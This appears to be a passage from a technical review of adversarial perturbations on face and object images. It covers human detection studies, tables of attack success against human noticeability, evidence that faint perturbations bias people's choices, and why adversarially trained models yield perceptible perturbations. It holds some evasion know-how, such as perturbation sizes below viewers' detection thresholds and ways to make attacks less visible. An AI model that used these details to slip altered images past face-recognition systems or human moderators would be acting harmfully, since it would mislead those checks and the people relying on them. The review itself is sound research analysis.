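A third arrangement shows the two pictures one after the other. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 people did about 138,000 trials in which they reported whether the two pictures were identical. The researchers used false alarms to correct the detection rates for bias, and included obvious differences every ten trials to check that people were paying attention. The perturbations targeted recording sites in the visual cortex, not a face classifier, but the procedure would work equally well for faces.

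Compression can make a perturbation more or less visible. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the finest detail in each block least precisely. This removes some of the noise but can leave blocky marks, which are easiest to see on smooth skin. The perturbation may still work after compression. Compressing the face-swapping defence's pictures to JPEG quality 50 hardly affected the protection. Luo and colleagues compressed their protected faces at quality settings from 95 down to 20, and face-recognition models then identified the right person 29.4% of the time, compared with 30.1% without compression. Both experiments measured the effect on models, so they don't show whether compression can hide a perturbation from people while leaving its effect intact. This matters because most platforms recompress uploads.

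### Four attacks on a face-recognition model

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of how attack strength trades off against visibility on faces. Their attack targeted identity rather than age or another attribute. The network they attacked classifies two photographs as the same person if the distance between the embeddings of the faces is below 1.14. They took 500 matching pairs from LFW and altered one photograph in each until the network no longer classified the pair as a match.

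All four were black-box attacks, and three of them could submit at most 10,000 altered pictures per pair. NES tries small random changes and estimates the gradient from how the output responds. Bandits works similarly but reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. SimBA tries one simple change at a time and keeps those that help. Square recolours randomly placed squares. NES, Bandits and SimBA stop as soon as they succeed, while Square uses its full allowance on every picture.

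For each condition, the researchers selected 100 pictures, some altered and some not, and showed each to 11 online workers. Each worker first saw an unaltered face and a strongly perturbed one (ε = 50), then judged ten pictures as altered, not altered or impossible to tell. The most common answer among the 11 became the picture's label. "Human accuracy" is the proportion of the 100 pictures labelled correctly. The table gives selected results.

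| Attack | ε (Euclidean limit) | Average size used | Attack success | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 10 | 4.5 | 76.0% | 47% |
| NES | 20 | 5.9 | 99.8% | 60% |
| NES | 25 | 6.6 | 100% | 68% |
| NES | 50 | 9.1 | 100% | 82% |
| Bandits | 12 | 5.0 | 89.2% | 42% |
| Bandits | 20 | 6.7 | 99.8% | 54% |
| SimBA | 20 | 4.8 | 97.8% | 59% |
| Square | 12 | 8.5 | 85.8% | 71% |
| Square | 14 | 10.0 | 93.0% | 60% |
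| Square | 18 | 13.2 | 99.0% | 99% |

The perturbation sizes are Euclidean distances over the whole image, so ε = 20 does not mean that each pixel value changes by 20 levels. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues don't give the size of the cropped faces or the colour scale, so the distances can't be converted exactly to levels. For a crop of 160 by 160 pixels, an average size of 5.9 would correspond to a typical change of 5.4 levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 2.7 levels on a scale from −1 to 1.

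As ε rises from 10 to 50, NES's success rate rises from 76% to 100%, but human detection accuracy also rises, from 47% to 82%. Square is by far the most visible attack at ε = 18, but its average perturbation there is more than twice the size of NES's. When the actual perturbations are similar in size, NES is more visible. It gave 82% accuracy at 9.1, while Square gave 71% at 8.5 and 60% at 10.0. Square's visibility therefore seems to come mainly from how much it changes the image, and an attacker could reduce it by stopping earlier.

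Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack both succeeds every time and escapes detection. Their results fit this conclusion, but only because of one pair of photographs. Bandits at ε = 20 failed on one pair in 500, and human accuracy was 54%. NES at ε = 25 failed on none of 500, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, so the data can't distinguish a 99.8% success rate from 100%. Human accuracy is also uncertain. With 100 pictures, the standard error near 50% is 5 percentage points, which gives a range of about 44% to 64% for Bandits. Viewers could have been guessing, or they could have been detecting the perturbation fairly often. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same 11 workers judged all ten pictures in a survey and their errors may be related. Accuracy for Square fell from 71% to 60% and then rose to 95% as ε went from 12 to 14 to 16, which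 suggests that the surveys differed in more than the size of the perturbation.

The accuracy expected from guessing is also unclear. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues use 50%, but workers could answer that they couldn't tell, which can never match a picture's true label. This may explain why accuracy fell to 42% in one condition. Accuracy also combines hits and false alarms in one figure, so d′ can't be calculated from it.

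Other features of the design push the figures in different directions:

- A majority vote makes a perturbation look more detectable than it is for one person. If 11 people judged independently between two options and each was right 63% of the time, the majority would be right about 82% of the time.
- The strong example at the start taught workers what to look for, which probably helped them. It may also have made faint perturbations seem unaltered by comparison.
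- The researchers kept only pictures on which the attack had succeeded. For NES at ε = 10, this leaves out the 24% of pairs that were hardest to attack and might have needed more visible changes.
- Online workers may answer carelessly. Fazlija and colleagues put six attention checks among the 106 pictures in their study of object photographs, and excluded people who failed too many. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues describe no such checks, though the majority vote offers some protection.

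The study also concludes that neither Euclidean distance nor DSSIM, a measure of dissimilarity based on SSIM, is linearly related to human accuracy. No measure should be expected to be, since accuracy levels off near guessing for small perturbations and near 100% for large ones. A better test is whether perturbations of equal size are equally visible across attacks, and the results give some reason to doubt that they are. Accuracy was 54% for Bandits at an average size of 6.7 and 68% for NES at 6.6, a difference about twice its standard error. DSSIM rose almost in step with Euclidean distance, so reporting both added little.

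The DSSIM figures also allow a rough check of the PASS cutoff of 0.95. If DSSIM has its usual definition, (1 − SSIM)/2, an SSIM of 0.95 corresponds to a DSSIM of 0.025, which was the average for NES at ε = 20. The majority of workers labelled 60% of the NES pictures at that setting correctly, so the cutoff doesn't guarantee that a perturbation on a face is invisible, though it does exclude the obvious ones.

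### Tests that give the size in colour levels

Xu and colleagues' test is easier to relate to the usual ε. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of high-quality celebrity photographs side by side, one original and one perturbed, and asked whether the first was perturbed, the second was, or both were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of three perturbation sizes, for a total of 780 judgements per size. They answered correctly 35% of the time at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

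The researchers conclude that changes of 4 levels are indistinguishable in practice, because 35% is close to the one in three expected from guessing among three options. But the third option, "the same", was always wrong, so a viewer who saw no difference and said so would score 0%. A group could score 35% by guessing, or by spotting the perturbation in about a third of the pairs and answering "the same" for the rest.

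The accuracy at each size still gives approximate limits on how often viewers actually saw the perturbation. If viewers who saw nothing always answered "the same", the proportion who saw it equals the accuracy. If they always guessed between the first and second pictures, half of those guesses were right by luck, and the proportion is lower. The range is 0% to 35% at ε = 4, 22% to 61% at ε = 8, and 77% to 88% at ε = 16. Xu and colleagues also report a "Z-score" for each size, but these scores are close to the z-transforms of the accuracies, so they are not separate evidence. An ordinary two-option forced choice would have avoided the problem.

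In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, viewers had no original for comparison. The 72 participants, aged 20 to 50, saw each face on a 27-inch monitor for two seconds, then had ten seconds to rate its artefacts from 1 to 5. After practising on four pictures, each participant rated 25 originals and 25 pictures from each of three protection methods.

The new method received a 4 or 5, the scores for strong artefacts, in 34.5% of ratings. The figure was 61.1% for CMUA, an older method that adds the same pattern to every photograph, 74.1% for another method, Disrupt Attack, and 7.4% for untouched originals. Counting a 4 or 5 as a judgement that the picture was altered, and 7.4% as the false-alarm rate, gives a d′ of about 1.0 for the new method, 1.7 for CMUA and 2.1 for Disrupt Attack. These values are approximate because they pool ratings from people who may have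 used the scale differently. The percentages understate how often people saw artefacts, since a score of 2 meant slight artefacts.

The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it used ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels, while the older methods used 0.05, or about 13 levels. The new method also relit the face, so its 34.5% doesn't measure the visibility of the noise alone. The study shows that the complete method looks better than the older methods at the settings each needed, but not that its noise would be less visible at the same size.

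The study also shows that automatic measures can mislead. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, was 156 for CMUA and 61 for Disrupt Attack, so by this measure CMUA is much rougher. But people gave Disrupt Attack more bad ratings. CLIP-IQA, a quality score from a model trained on pictures and text, was also worse for Disrupt Attack, at 0.22 compared with 0.37 for CMUA (higher is better). Both measures correctly ranked the new method first, so looking only at which method came first would not have revealed the disagreement.

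A pilot test suggests a similar threshold. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), a study of models of brain responses, reports that ε = 5 was below the threshold at which viewers detected noise. Here ε is a Euclidean limit on the perturbation for images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so it corresponds to about 3 levels per value. The evidence is weak because the paper describes the pilot in one sentence, without the number of participants or the rule for setting the threshold. The result is also not specific to faces.

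The most detailed test of small perturbations used photographs of birds. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged 50 single pictures as perturbed or not, at ε = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but called most pictures perturbed at 4 levels and more than 80% at 8 levels. These rates may have been raised by the design, because four out of five pictures were perturbed, which favours answering "perturbed" often, and each bird appeared in all five versions, so viewers could compare them from memory.

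These tests suggest that careful viewers begin to notice calculated noise on faces at between 3 and 8 levels. At 16 levels, most people can see it when the original is beside it. Changes of 1 or 2 levels, which were enough to flip the simple classifier's decision in the linear example, are probably invisible at normal viewing size. However, the direct evidence for that estimate comes from bird images, and smooth skin could make the threshold for faces somewhat lower. Yang and colleagues' attack on ten attributes used ε = 8, at the upper end of the range, where many viewers would notice a difference in a side-by-side comparison.

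### Noticing a change and objecting to it

Some studies ask whether people would accept an altered photograph of a face rather than whether they can detect the alteration. In *Face-Off* (2020), 167 online workers rated portraits with increasingly strong perturbations, and another 163 rated photographs in which the face was only a small part of the scene. Most people tolerated stronger perturbations in these photographs than in the portraits, and people who cared more about privacy tolerated stronger perturbations overall. The answers depend on what participants thought they would gain, so they can't be converted into a visibility threshold.

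Lagogiannis and colleagues deliberately made the change visible. They trained filters that disrupt face recognition while imitating popular Instagram filters, then asked 630 people to rate how acceptable the results were. Participants found them significantly more acceptable than those of earlier methods designed to be imperceptible. They could presumably see the change in colour and tone, but it looked like an edit people make to their own photographs.

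Systems that rely on human checkers to catch perturbed faces may miss them even when the perturbation is visible. People routinely filter and retouch photographs before posting them, and phones process pictures as they take them. A moderator may therefore notice unusual colours or slight grain in a portrait and still have no reason to think that someone altered it to mislead an age model.

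## Whether faint perturbations bias human choices: the evidence from object photographs

A perturbation that nobody finds suspicious could still influence what people think they see. The main evidence for this comes from two studies, from 2018 and 2023, by overlapping teams mostly at Google. Participants in both judged photographs of animals, vegetables and everyday objects. Neither tested judgements of age, expression, trustworthiness or any other facial attribute, so they don't show whether the same thing happens with faces.

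### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

People with plenty of time make almost no mistakes about a clear photograph, so a weak influence on their answers is very hard to measure. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, called masks, that interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The short display also leaves less time for feedback between brain areas, and the networks used to calculate the perturbations have no such feedback.

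Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they sorted pictures into one pair of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage), with a little over two seconds to press a button. Some pictures were untouched. Others had a perturbation of ε = 32 aimed at the opposite category, and the researchers kept only those that misled all ten of their networks. The rest were controls with the same perturbation flipped upside down.

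Participants made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the untouched pictures or the flipped controls. Counting each person once for each pair of categories they worked on gives 91 results. Elsayed and colleagues report lower accuracy on perturbed than on untouched pictures in 69 of these, and lower accuracy than on flipped controls in 61. The 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues presents the same data as its Experiment 1, so that experiment is not a replication. The paper estimates that the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control (95% confidence interval). The calculation seems to treat the 91 results as coming from 91 people, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

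A higher error rate does not prove that people saw a dog in a picture of a cat. The perturbation is fitted to the picture, so it may cover the edges that make the cat recognisable, while the upside-down copy used as a control covers less important parts. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection and accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original result. When they repeated the task for cats and dogs with 50 online participants and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% on perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% on the controls. This result also weakens the assumption in the 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues that people with unlimited time would name these pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues support that assumption mainly by inviting readers to look at examples.

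Trials on which both answers were wrong provide better evidence of a shift towards the target. In a session on cats and dogs, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "cat" or "dog", this time at ε = 40, and have to choose between the two. If the perturbation only made the aeroplane harder to see, its target would not affect the answer. But for all three pairs of categories, participants chose the target more than half the time. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables.

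The bias was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This may mean that the perturbation mostly affects first impressions. It may also mean that some pictures were less effective and left people undecided for longer.

These perturbations were far from faint. Most people can see a perturbation half as large on a face when the original is beside it. The 2018 paper does include a picture of a cat that looks somewhat more like a dog at ε = 8, but the researchers picked it because it already resembled a dog and did not use it in the experiment.

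### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, using the untimed side-by-side comparisons described earlier. Both versions of a photograph show the same object, so people cannot use the object to choose between them, and even a slight influence from the perturbation can show up in their choices.

The experiments ran online with about 100 people for each target category or pair of categories. Each person made 96 comparisons, with perturbations of ε = 2, 4, 8 or 16, and answered eight check questions with obvious answers. The session ended early for anyone who failed one check (two in Experiment 4). The table uses cats as an example.

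| Experiment | People | The two versions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat perturbed to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same cat perturbed to lower it | Which looks more cat-like? |
| 3 | 396 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | Which looks more cat-like? |
| 4 | 389 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more cat-like? In other blocks of trials: which looks more truck-like? |

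Experiment 2 addresses a natural question but has a weak control. The perturbation that raises the "cat" score might simply sharpen the picture while the other perturbation blurs it, and people could reasonably judge a sharper cat to be more cat-like.

Experiment 3 rules out differences in the noise itself, because both versions contain the same perturbation, mirrored in one of them. The researchers mirrored it from left to right because the two sides of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The mirrored noise is therefore more likely to fall on similar content, which makes this control stricter than the upside-down control from 2018. Mirroring still does not make the noise equally visible in both versions, so the researchers also ran the distortion check mentioned earlier.

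Experiment 4 avoids this problem by asking opposite questions about the same two pictures. Someone who always prefers the sharper picture, or the rougher one, will choose the same omelette picture whether the question is about cats or trucks. That choice agrees with the perturbation for one question and disagrees for the other, so the preference cancels out. But the questions make little sense, and people may interpret them in different ways.

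In all three experiments, participants chose the predicted version more often than chance. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they chose it on about 53% to 55% of trials in Experiment 2 and 55% to 57% in the other two. The bias grew with ε. At ε = 2, it was small but statistically significant in each experiment after correction for testing several sizes. Choices of the predicted version were above chance for every category or pair of categories, though the bias was stronger for some than for others.

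Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual pictures caused the overall bias. In Experiment 4, the bias for individual pictures was roughly normally distributed, which suggests that they did not. When the researchers shuffled the data, the effects disappeared, as they should if the link between perturbation and choice is real.

Even Experiment 4 does not rule out one alternative explanation. Each of its four target pairs combined an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). Perturbations aimed at animals might add something like fur or curves, and those aimed at objects might add straight edges. Viewers could then answer correctly about cats and trucks without picking up anything specific to either.

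The opposite-question control would be less effective for age, because "older" and "younger" are opposite ends of one scale, whereas "cat" and "truck" are separate categories. Suppose viewers compare a portrait perturbed to look older with one perturbed to look younger, and the "older" version happens to have rougher noise. A viewer who associates rough skin with age would choose the rougher portrait as older and the smoother one as younger, agreeing with the perturbation both times. An experiment on age would therefore also need flipped controls.

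### Whether viewers could see the noise

In the 2023 study, the researchers used MS-SSIM, a version of structural similarity that compares pictures at several levels of detail, to measure how conspicuous each perturbation was. They found no credible evidence that more conspicuous perturbations had more influence. They also showed people perturbed pictures one at a time and asked what was in them. People made relatively few errors even at ε = 16, so the objects remained recognisable.

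Participants never had to say whether a picture had been altered. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They point out that people often use perceptual signals too weak to be confident about or even aware of. But a participant could be unsure which omelette looks more like a cat and still see grain in both, so the feeling of choosing arbitrarily does not show that the noise was invisible.

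The closest detection test is the survey with bird photographs in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Its participants did poorly at ε = 2, even though they had seen examples at ε = 1 and ε = 8 beforehand. However, the perturbations in the 2023 study may have been easier to see at the same ε. Veerabadran and colleagues designed them to keep working when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, moved, or shrunk to half its width, because participants' screens and seating would differ. Very fine noise rarely survives such changes, so the perturbations probably contained coarser patterns. A casual viewer would probably still miss them at ε = 2.

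### How large an effect 52% is

The earlier figures of 52% for people and 85.3% for a network at ε = 2 come from Experiment 4. If the four sizes appeared equally often, each person judged 24 pairs at ε = 2. Someone guessing would match the perturbation on 12 of them on average, and the average participant matched it on about 12.5. The effect is far too small to see in one person's answers, and was measurable only because 389 people made more than 9,000 such choices.

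Reversing the forced-choice formula shows where the d′ of 0.07 mentioned earlier comes from:

d′ = √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 1.41 × 0.050 ≈ 0.07

That is about 7% of a standard deviation of the viewer's own variability. The network's 85.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, roughly twenty times as large. The comparison is loose because a network normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture, so its variability comes from differences between pictures.

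The same arithmetic gives an idea of what such an effect would mean for age. Suppose that a viewer's estimates of a face's age vary with a standard deviation of 4 years, close to the spread between viewers that Foitos and colleagues obtained. An effect of the same strength would then be

0.07 × 4 years ≈ 0.3 years

or between three and four months. This would be the difference between a portrait perturbed to look older and the same portrait perturbed to look younger, so each would differ from the original by perhaps half as much. At 56%, roughly the average over all four sizes, d′ is 0.21 and the difference would be about 0.9 years.

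This is only an illustration, since the experiments did not involve faces or ages. The true figure could be lower, because a viewer who is unsure how old someone is will be unsure about both versions in the same way. That shared uncertainty cancels out in a side-by-side comparison, leaving less than 4 years of relevant variability. The true figure could also be higher, because inattentive viewers answer at random and pull the average towards 50%.

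In Experiment 4, the average bias at ε = 2 was 0.18 times the standard deviation across participants. A similar experiment on faces would need about 240 participants, each judging 24 pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting an equally strong bias at the 5% significance level.

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. This is true of the choices they measured, but it doesn't mean that 2% of people who see a perturbed photograph online will be misled by it. The participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures in which the object gave no clue to the answer. Someone scrolling past a single photograph of an omelette makes no such choice and will see an omelette. However, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, 2023) reports much stronger effects with adversarially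 trained models, so perturbations calculated on ordinary networks may understate how large the effect can be.

The network's bias also predicted poorly which pictures would influence people. Across individual pictures, its correlation with the human bias was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. These correlations are low partly because each picture received only about two dozen human judgements, which makes the human figures noisy. Even so, an attacker could not rely on a network's response to identify the few photographs that would affect people most.

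### Convolution and self-attention

Perturbations made with some networks may influence people more than those made with others. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and builds larger patterns layer by layer, a design inspired partly by the primate visual system. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. If perturbations influence people because convolutional networks are built somewhat like the brain, perturbations from self-attention networks should have less effect.

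Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same data, to almost the same accuracy, and ran a version of Experiment 4 with each kind. People chose the predicted version on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention ones. Both figures were above chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Similarity between convolution and the brain's wiring therefore can't be the main reason perturbations transfer to people. The researchers propose instead that people and both kinds of network are sensitive to the same subtle statistical regularities in photographs.

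In Experiment 5, the researchers used each kind of network to perturb the same photograph towards the same category, at ε = 16, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that category. People chose the self-attention version on roughly 60% to 63% of trials. Perturbations from the self-attention networks contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was weak (0.16). On a test that sets shape against texture, the self-attention model also relied on shape somewhat more often than the other model (46.9% of the time compared with 41.7%).

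The preference in Experiment 5 is much larger than the difference between 51.5% and 52.5%, but the experiment has a weaker control. Both versions had the same target, so no opposite question could cancel out a general preference for one of them. People may have chosen the self-attention version because it had more visible structure, and might have done so whichever category they were asked about. The two kinds of picture did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast, but this rules out only the simplest explanations.

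Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to their networks that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, and suspected that it helped perturbations transfer to people. In the later study, Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong benefit from such a layer.

### Guessing what the machine answered

Other research asks whether people can work out why a machine gave a strange answer. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns generated from scratch that mean nothing to most people but a network confidently labels as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others were handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered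 objects with altered surface textures.

Across eight experiments, most participants guessed the machine's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such pictures. In one experiment they asked participants "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the machine's label, and gave them 48 labels to choose from. The result was almost the same.

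*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and objected to the measure. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. They recommend reporting the average proportion of pictures on which people and the machine agree. The table gives both measures for six of the experiments.

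| Pictures and options | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
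| Objects with altered texture: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The percentage of people above chance shows how widespread the tendency to agree is, while the average shows how strong it is. For example, agreement on the altered digits is widespread but weak.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own to find out what the remaining agreement depends on. In one, people chose among four labels for pictures that a network had already labelled, such as an orange curve it called "volcano". When the other three labels were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of the pictures, where guessing would give 25%. When the other labels shared some obvious feature with the picture, such as "lighter" or "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. People seemed to be ruling out labels that clearly didn't fit and guessing among the rest.

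How often people agreed with the network also depended heavily on which images the researchers chose. Dujmović and colleagues took several fooling images that a network had put in the same category with equal confidence, and asked one group of people which looked most and least like that category. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the best examples and below chance on the worst. On a new set of fooling images that looked like television static, agreement was no better than chance. Images that fooled ten networks at once did not increase agreement when the alternative labels were well chosen.

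Lepori and Firestone, however, argue from research on distorted speech in *Can You Hear Me Now?* that people may know more about a stimulus than they can report, so a direct question can underestimate how much they have in common with a machine. Asking them to name a sound or picture might show no agreement where a more sensitive comparison, such as one using pairs of nearly identical photographs, would show some.

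### Which objections apply to the 2023 experiments

The objection to counting how many people scored above chance doesn't apply to Veerabadran and colleagues, because they report how often people chose the predicted version, and readers are unlikely to mistake 52% for strong agreement. They also used ordinary photographs with limited perturbations, so the failures with static and other fooling images don't directly contradict their results.

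The choice of pictures remains a partial concern. The effect did not come from a few odd examples, but its strength varied by category. The main significance tests compare averages across people, so they are good evidence that other people would respond to these photographs in the same way, but weaker evidence that the effect would hold for new photographs, and weaker still for portraits.

The objection about response options is the strongest, because Experiment 4 contrasted only animals with manufactured objects. A stricter test would pair "cat" with "fox", or with another animal that has similar fur and a similar outline. The 2018 study did use closely related pairs, such as cats and dogs, but with large perturbations and very short displays. Dujmović and colleagues accept that its effect was real, but call it small and suggest that people were responding to superficial features.

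Agreement based on fur-like texture is weak evidence that networks see as people do, but a shift caused by such a superficial feature still matters if the concern is that an attacker could influence people's choices. Zhou and Firestone's distinction between what something looks like and what people think it is matters more for judgements of faces. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. Similarly, a participant who chooses the more cat-like omelette has made a comparison without changing their mind about what is on the plate. The same applies to choosing the older of two portraits.

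Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could ever detect the target of a perturbation made of tiny changes to every pixel, even in a forced choice, because of the limits of eyesight and screens. The result at ε = 2 barely counts against that view. Some of the perturbations they had in mind were also smaller than one colour level, so they would disappear when displayed.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2023 experiments by late 2026. In the most recent related study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested agreement between classifiers and people in a different way. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed (one might favour "lion" and the other "race car"), then asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels.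 Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and one of them had to agree with whatever the participant chose. It is therefore not evidence that the classifiers matched people poorly, but it does matter that no classifier did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers therefore matched people's judgements of these unusual pictures fairly often, but less often than other people did.

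## Why perturbations from adversarially trained models affect people more

Perturbations calculated on ordinary networks barely influence people; Veerabadran and colleagues, for example, measured 52% at ε = 2. In the main experiment, perturbations from adversarially trained models made most viewers name a different animal, while perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Part of the explanation is how adversarial training changes a model's gradient.

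### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a fixed limit:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

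Here θ is the weights, x a picture, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as those that change no colour value by more than 4 levels. The inner maximum is an attack, which developers approximate with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures, with their correct labels. The best perturbations depend on the weights, so the procedure calculates new ones for the next batch each time the weights change.

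Adversarial training protects a classifier only partly. Reznik and colleagues made their pictures with four classifiers, all adversarially trained with ε = 4. These classifiers labelled 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong attack of that size. Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple setting.

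A linear classifier shows why adversarial training changes which features a model uses. Suppose one colour value is on average 1 level higher in young faces than in old ones. Giving it a weight of *a* widens the gap between the two groups' average scores by *a*. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 2 levels can lower it in every young face and raise it in every old one, which narrows the gap by 4*a*. Using the value therefore helps on ordinary photographs but hurts under attack, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. A value that differs by 30 levels, perhaps because it falls on a crease beside the mouth, still adds 26*a* to the gap under attack, so it keeps its weight.

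An ordinary classifier can therefore rely on thousands of faint differences, and its gradient looks like random noise. Adversarial training forces a classifier to rely on large differences, which people can usually see.

### Why the gradients look different

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, explain that changing a picture to raise an ordinary deep network's score for some category generally produces a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembles the target category. They found the same resemblance with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of a picture. The effect therefore seems to come from robustness itself rather than from one training method. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually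 Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks directly to have human-like gradients made them more robust.

The noisy-looking gradient of an ordinary network can still carry real information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed photographs towards other labels, relabelled each photograph with its target, and trained a new network on them. The new labels looked wrong to people, but the network still learned to classify ordinary photographs. It must have used faint patterns that go with each category in real pictures, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some perturbations use no such features and instead exploit quirks of one particular set of weights. There is little reason to expect these perturbations to influence people.

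Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometrical explanation. Only a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of colour values look like photographs, and these form something like a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all arrays. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by widening a smile, while moving off it adds static. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, a model's gradient lies along the surface to exactly the degree that the model's output is insensitive to changes off it.

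Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, yet it mainly suppresses the response to static. The proposed explanation is that the model must also classify real photographs correctly, so it has to stay sensitive to some changes along the surface but can ignore other changes without losing accuracy. The ideal classifier's gradient is even narrower and covers only the parts of a picture that distinguish the categories, such as the bird but not the branch behind it.

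Srinivas and colleagues tested this by comparing gradients with those of image-generating models, a stand-in for human perception. They also identified a regime of excessive robustness, where further training against perturbations affects both accuracy and the gradients' resemblance to real image features. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) also reports a trade-off between accuracy and how interpretable the gradients are.

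### Changing which animal people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether such perturbations change what people report. (The published version is titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.) They calculated perturbations on four networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at Euclidean limits of 1, 3 and 10. They designed some perturbations to move the network's answer away from the correct category and others to move it towards a particular wrong one. The perturbations ranged in size from 0.1 to 50, also measured as Euclidean distances.

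The researchers recruited 119 participants online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. Participants then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The table gives the results at a distance of 30.

| Change to the picture | Answers other than the original category | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | – |
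| Random noise | 13.4% | – |
| Perturbation from the ordinary network | Only a weak effect | No effect |
| Blend with a photograph of the target | – | No effect |
| Perturbation from the network trained at 3 | About 90% | About 60% |

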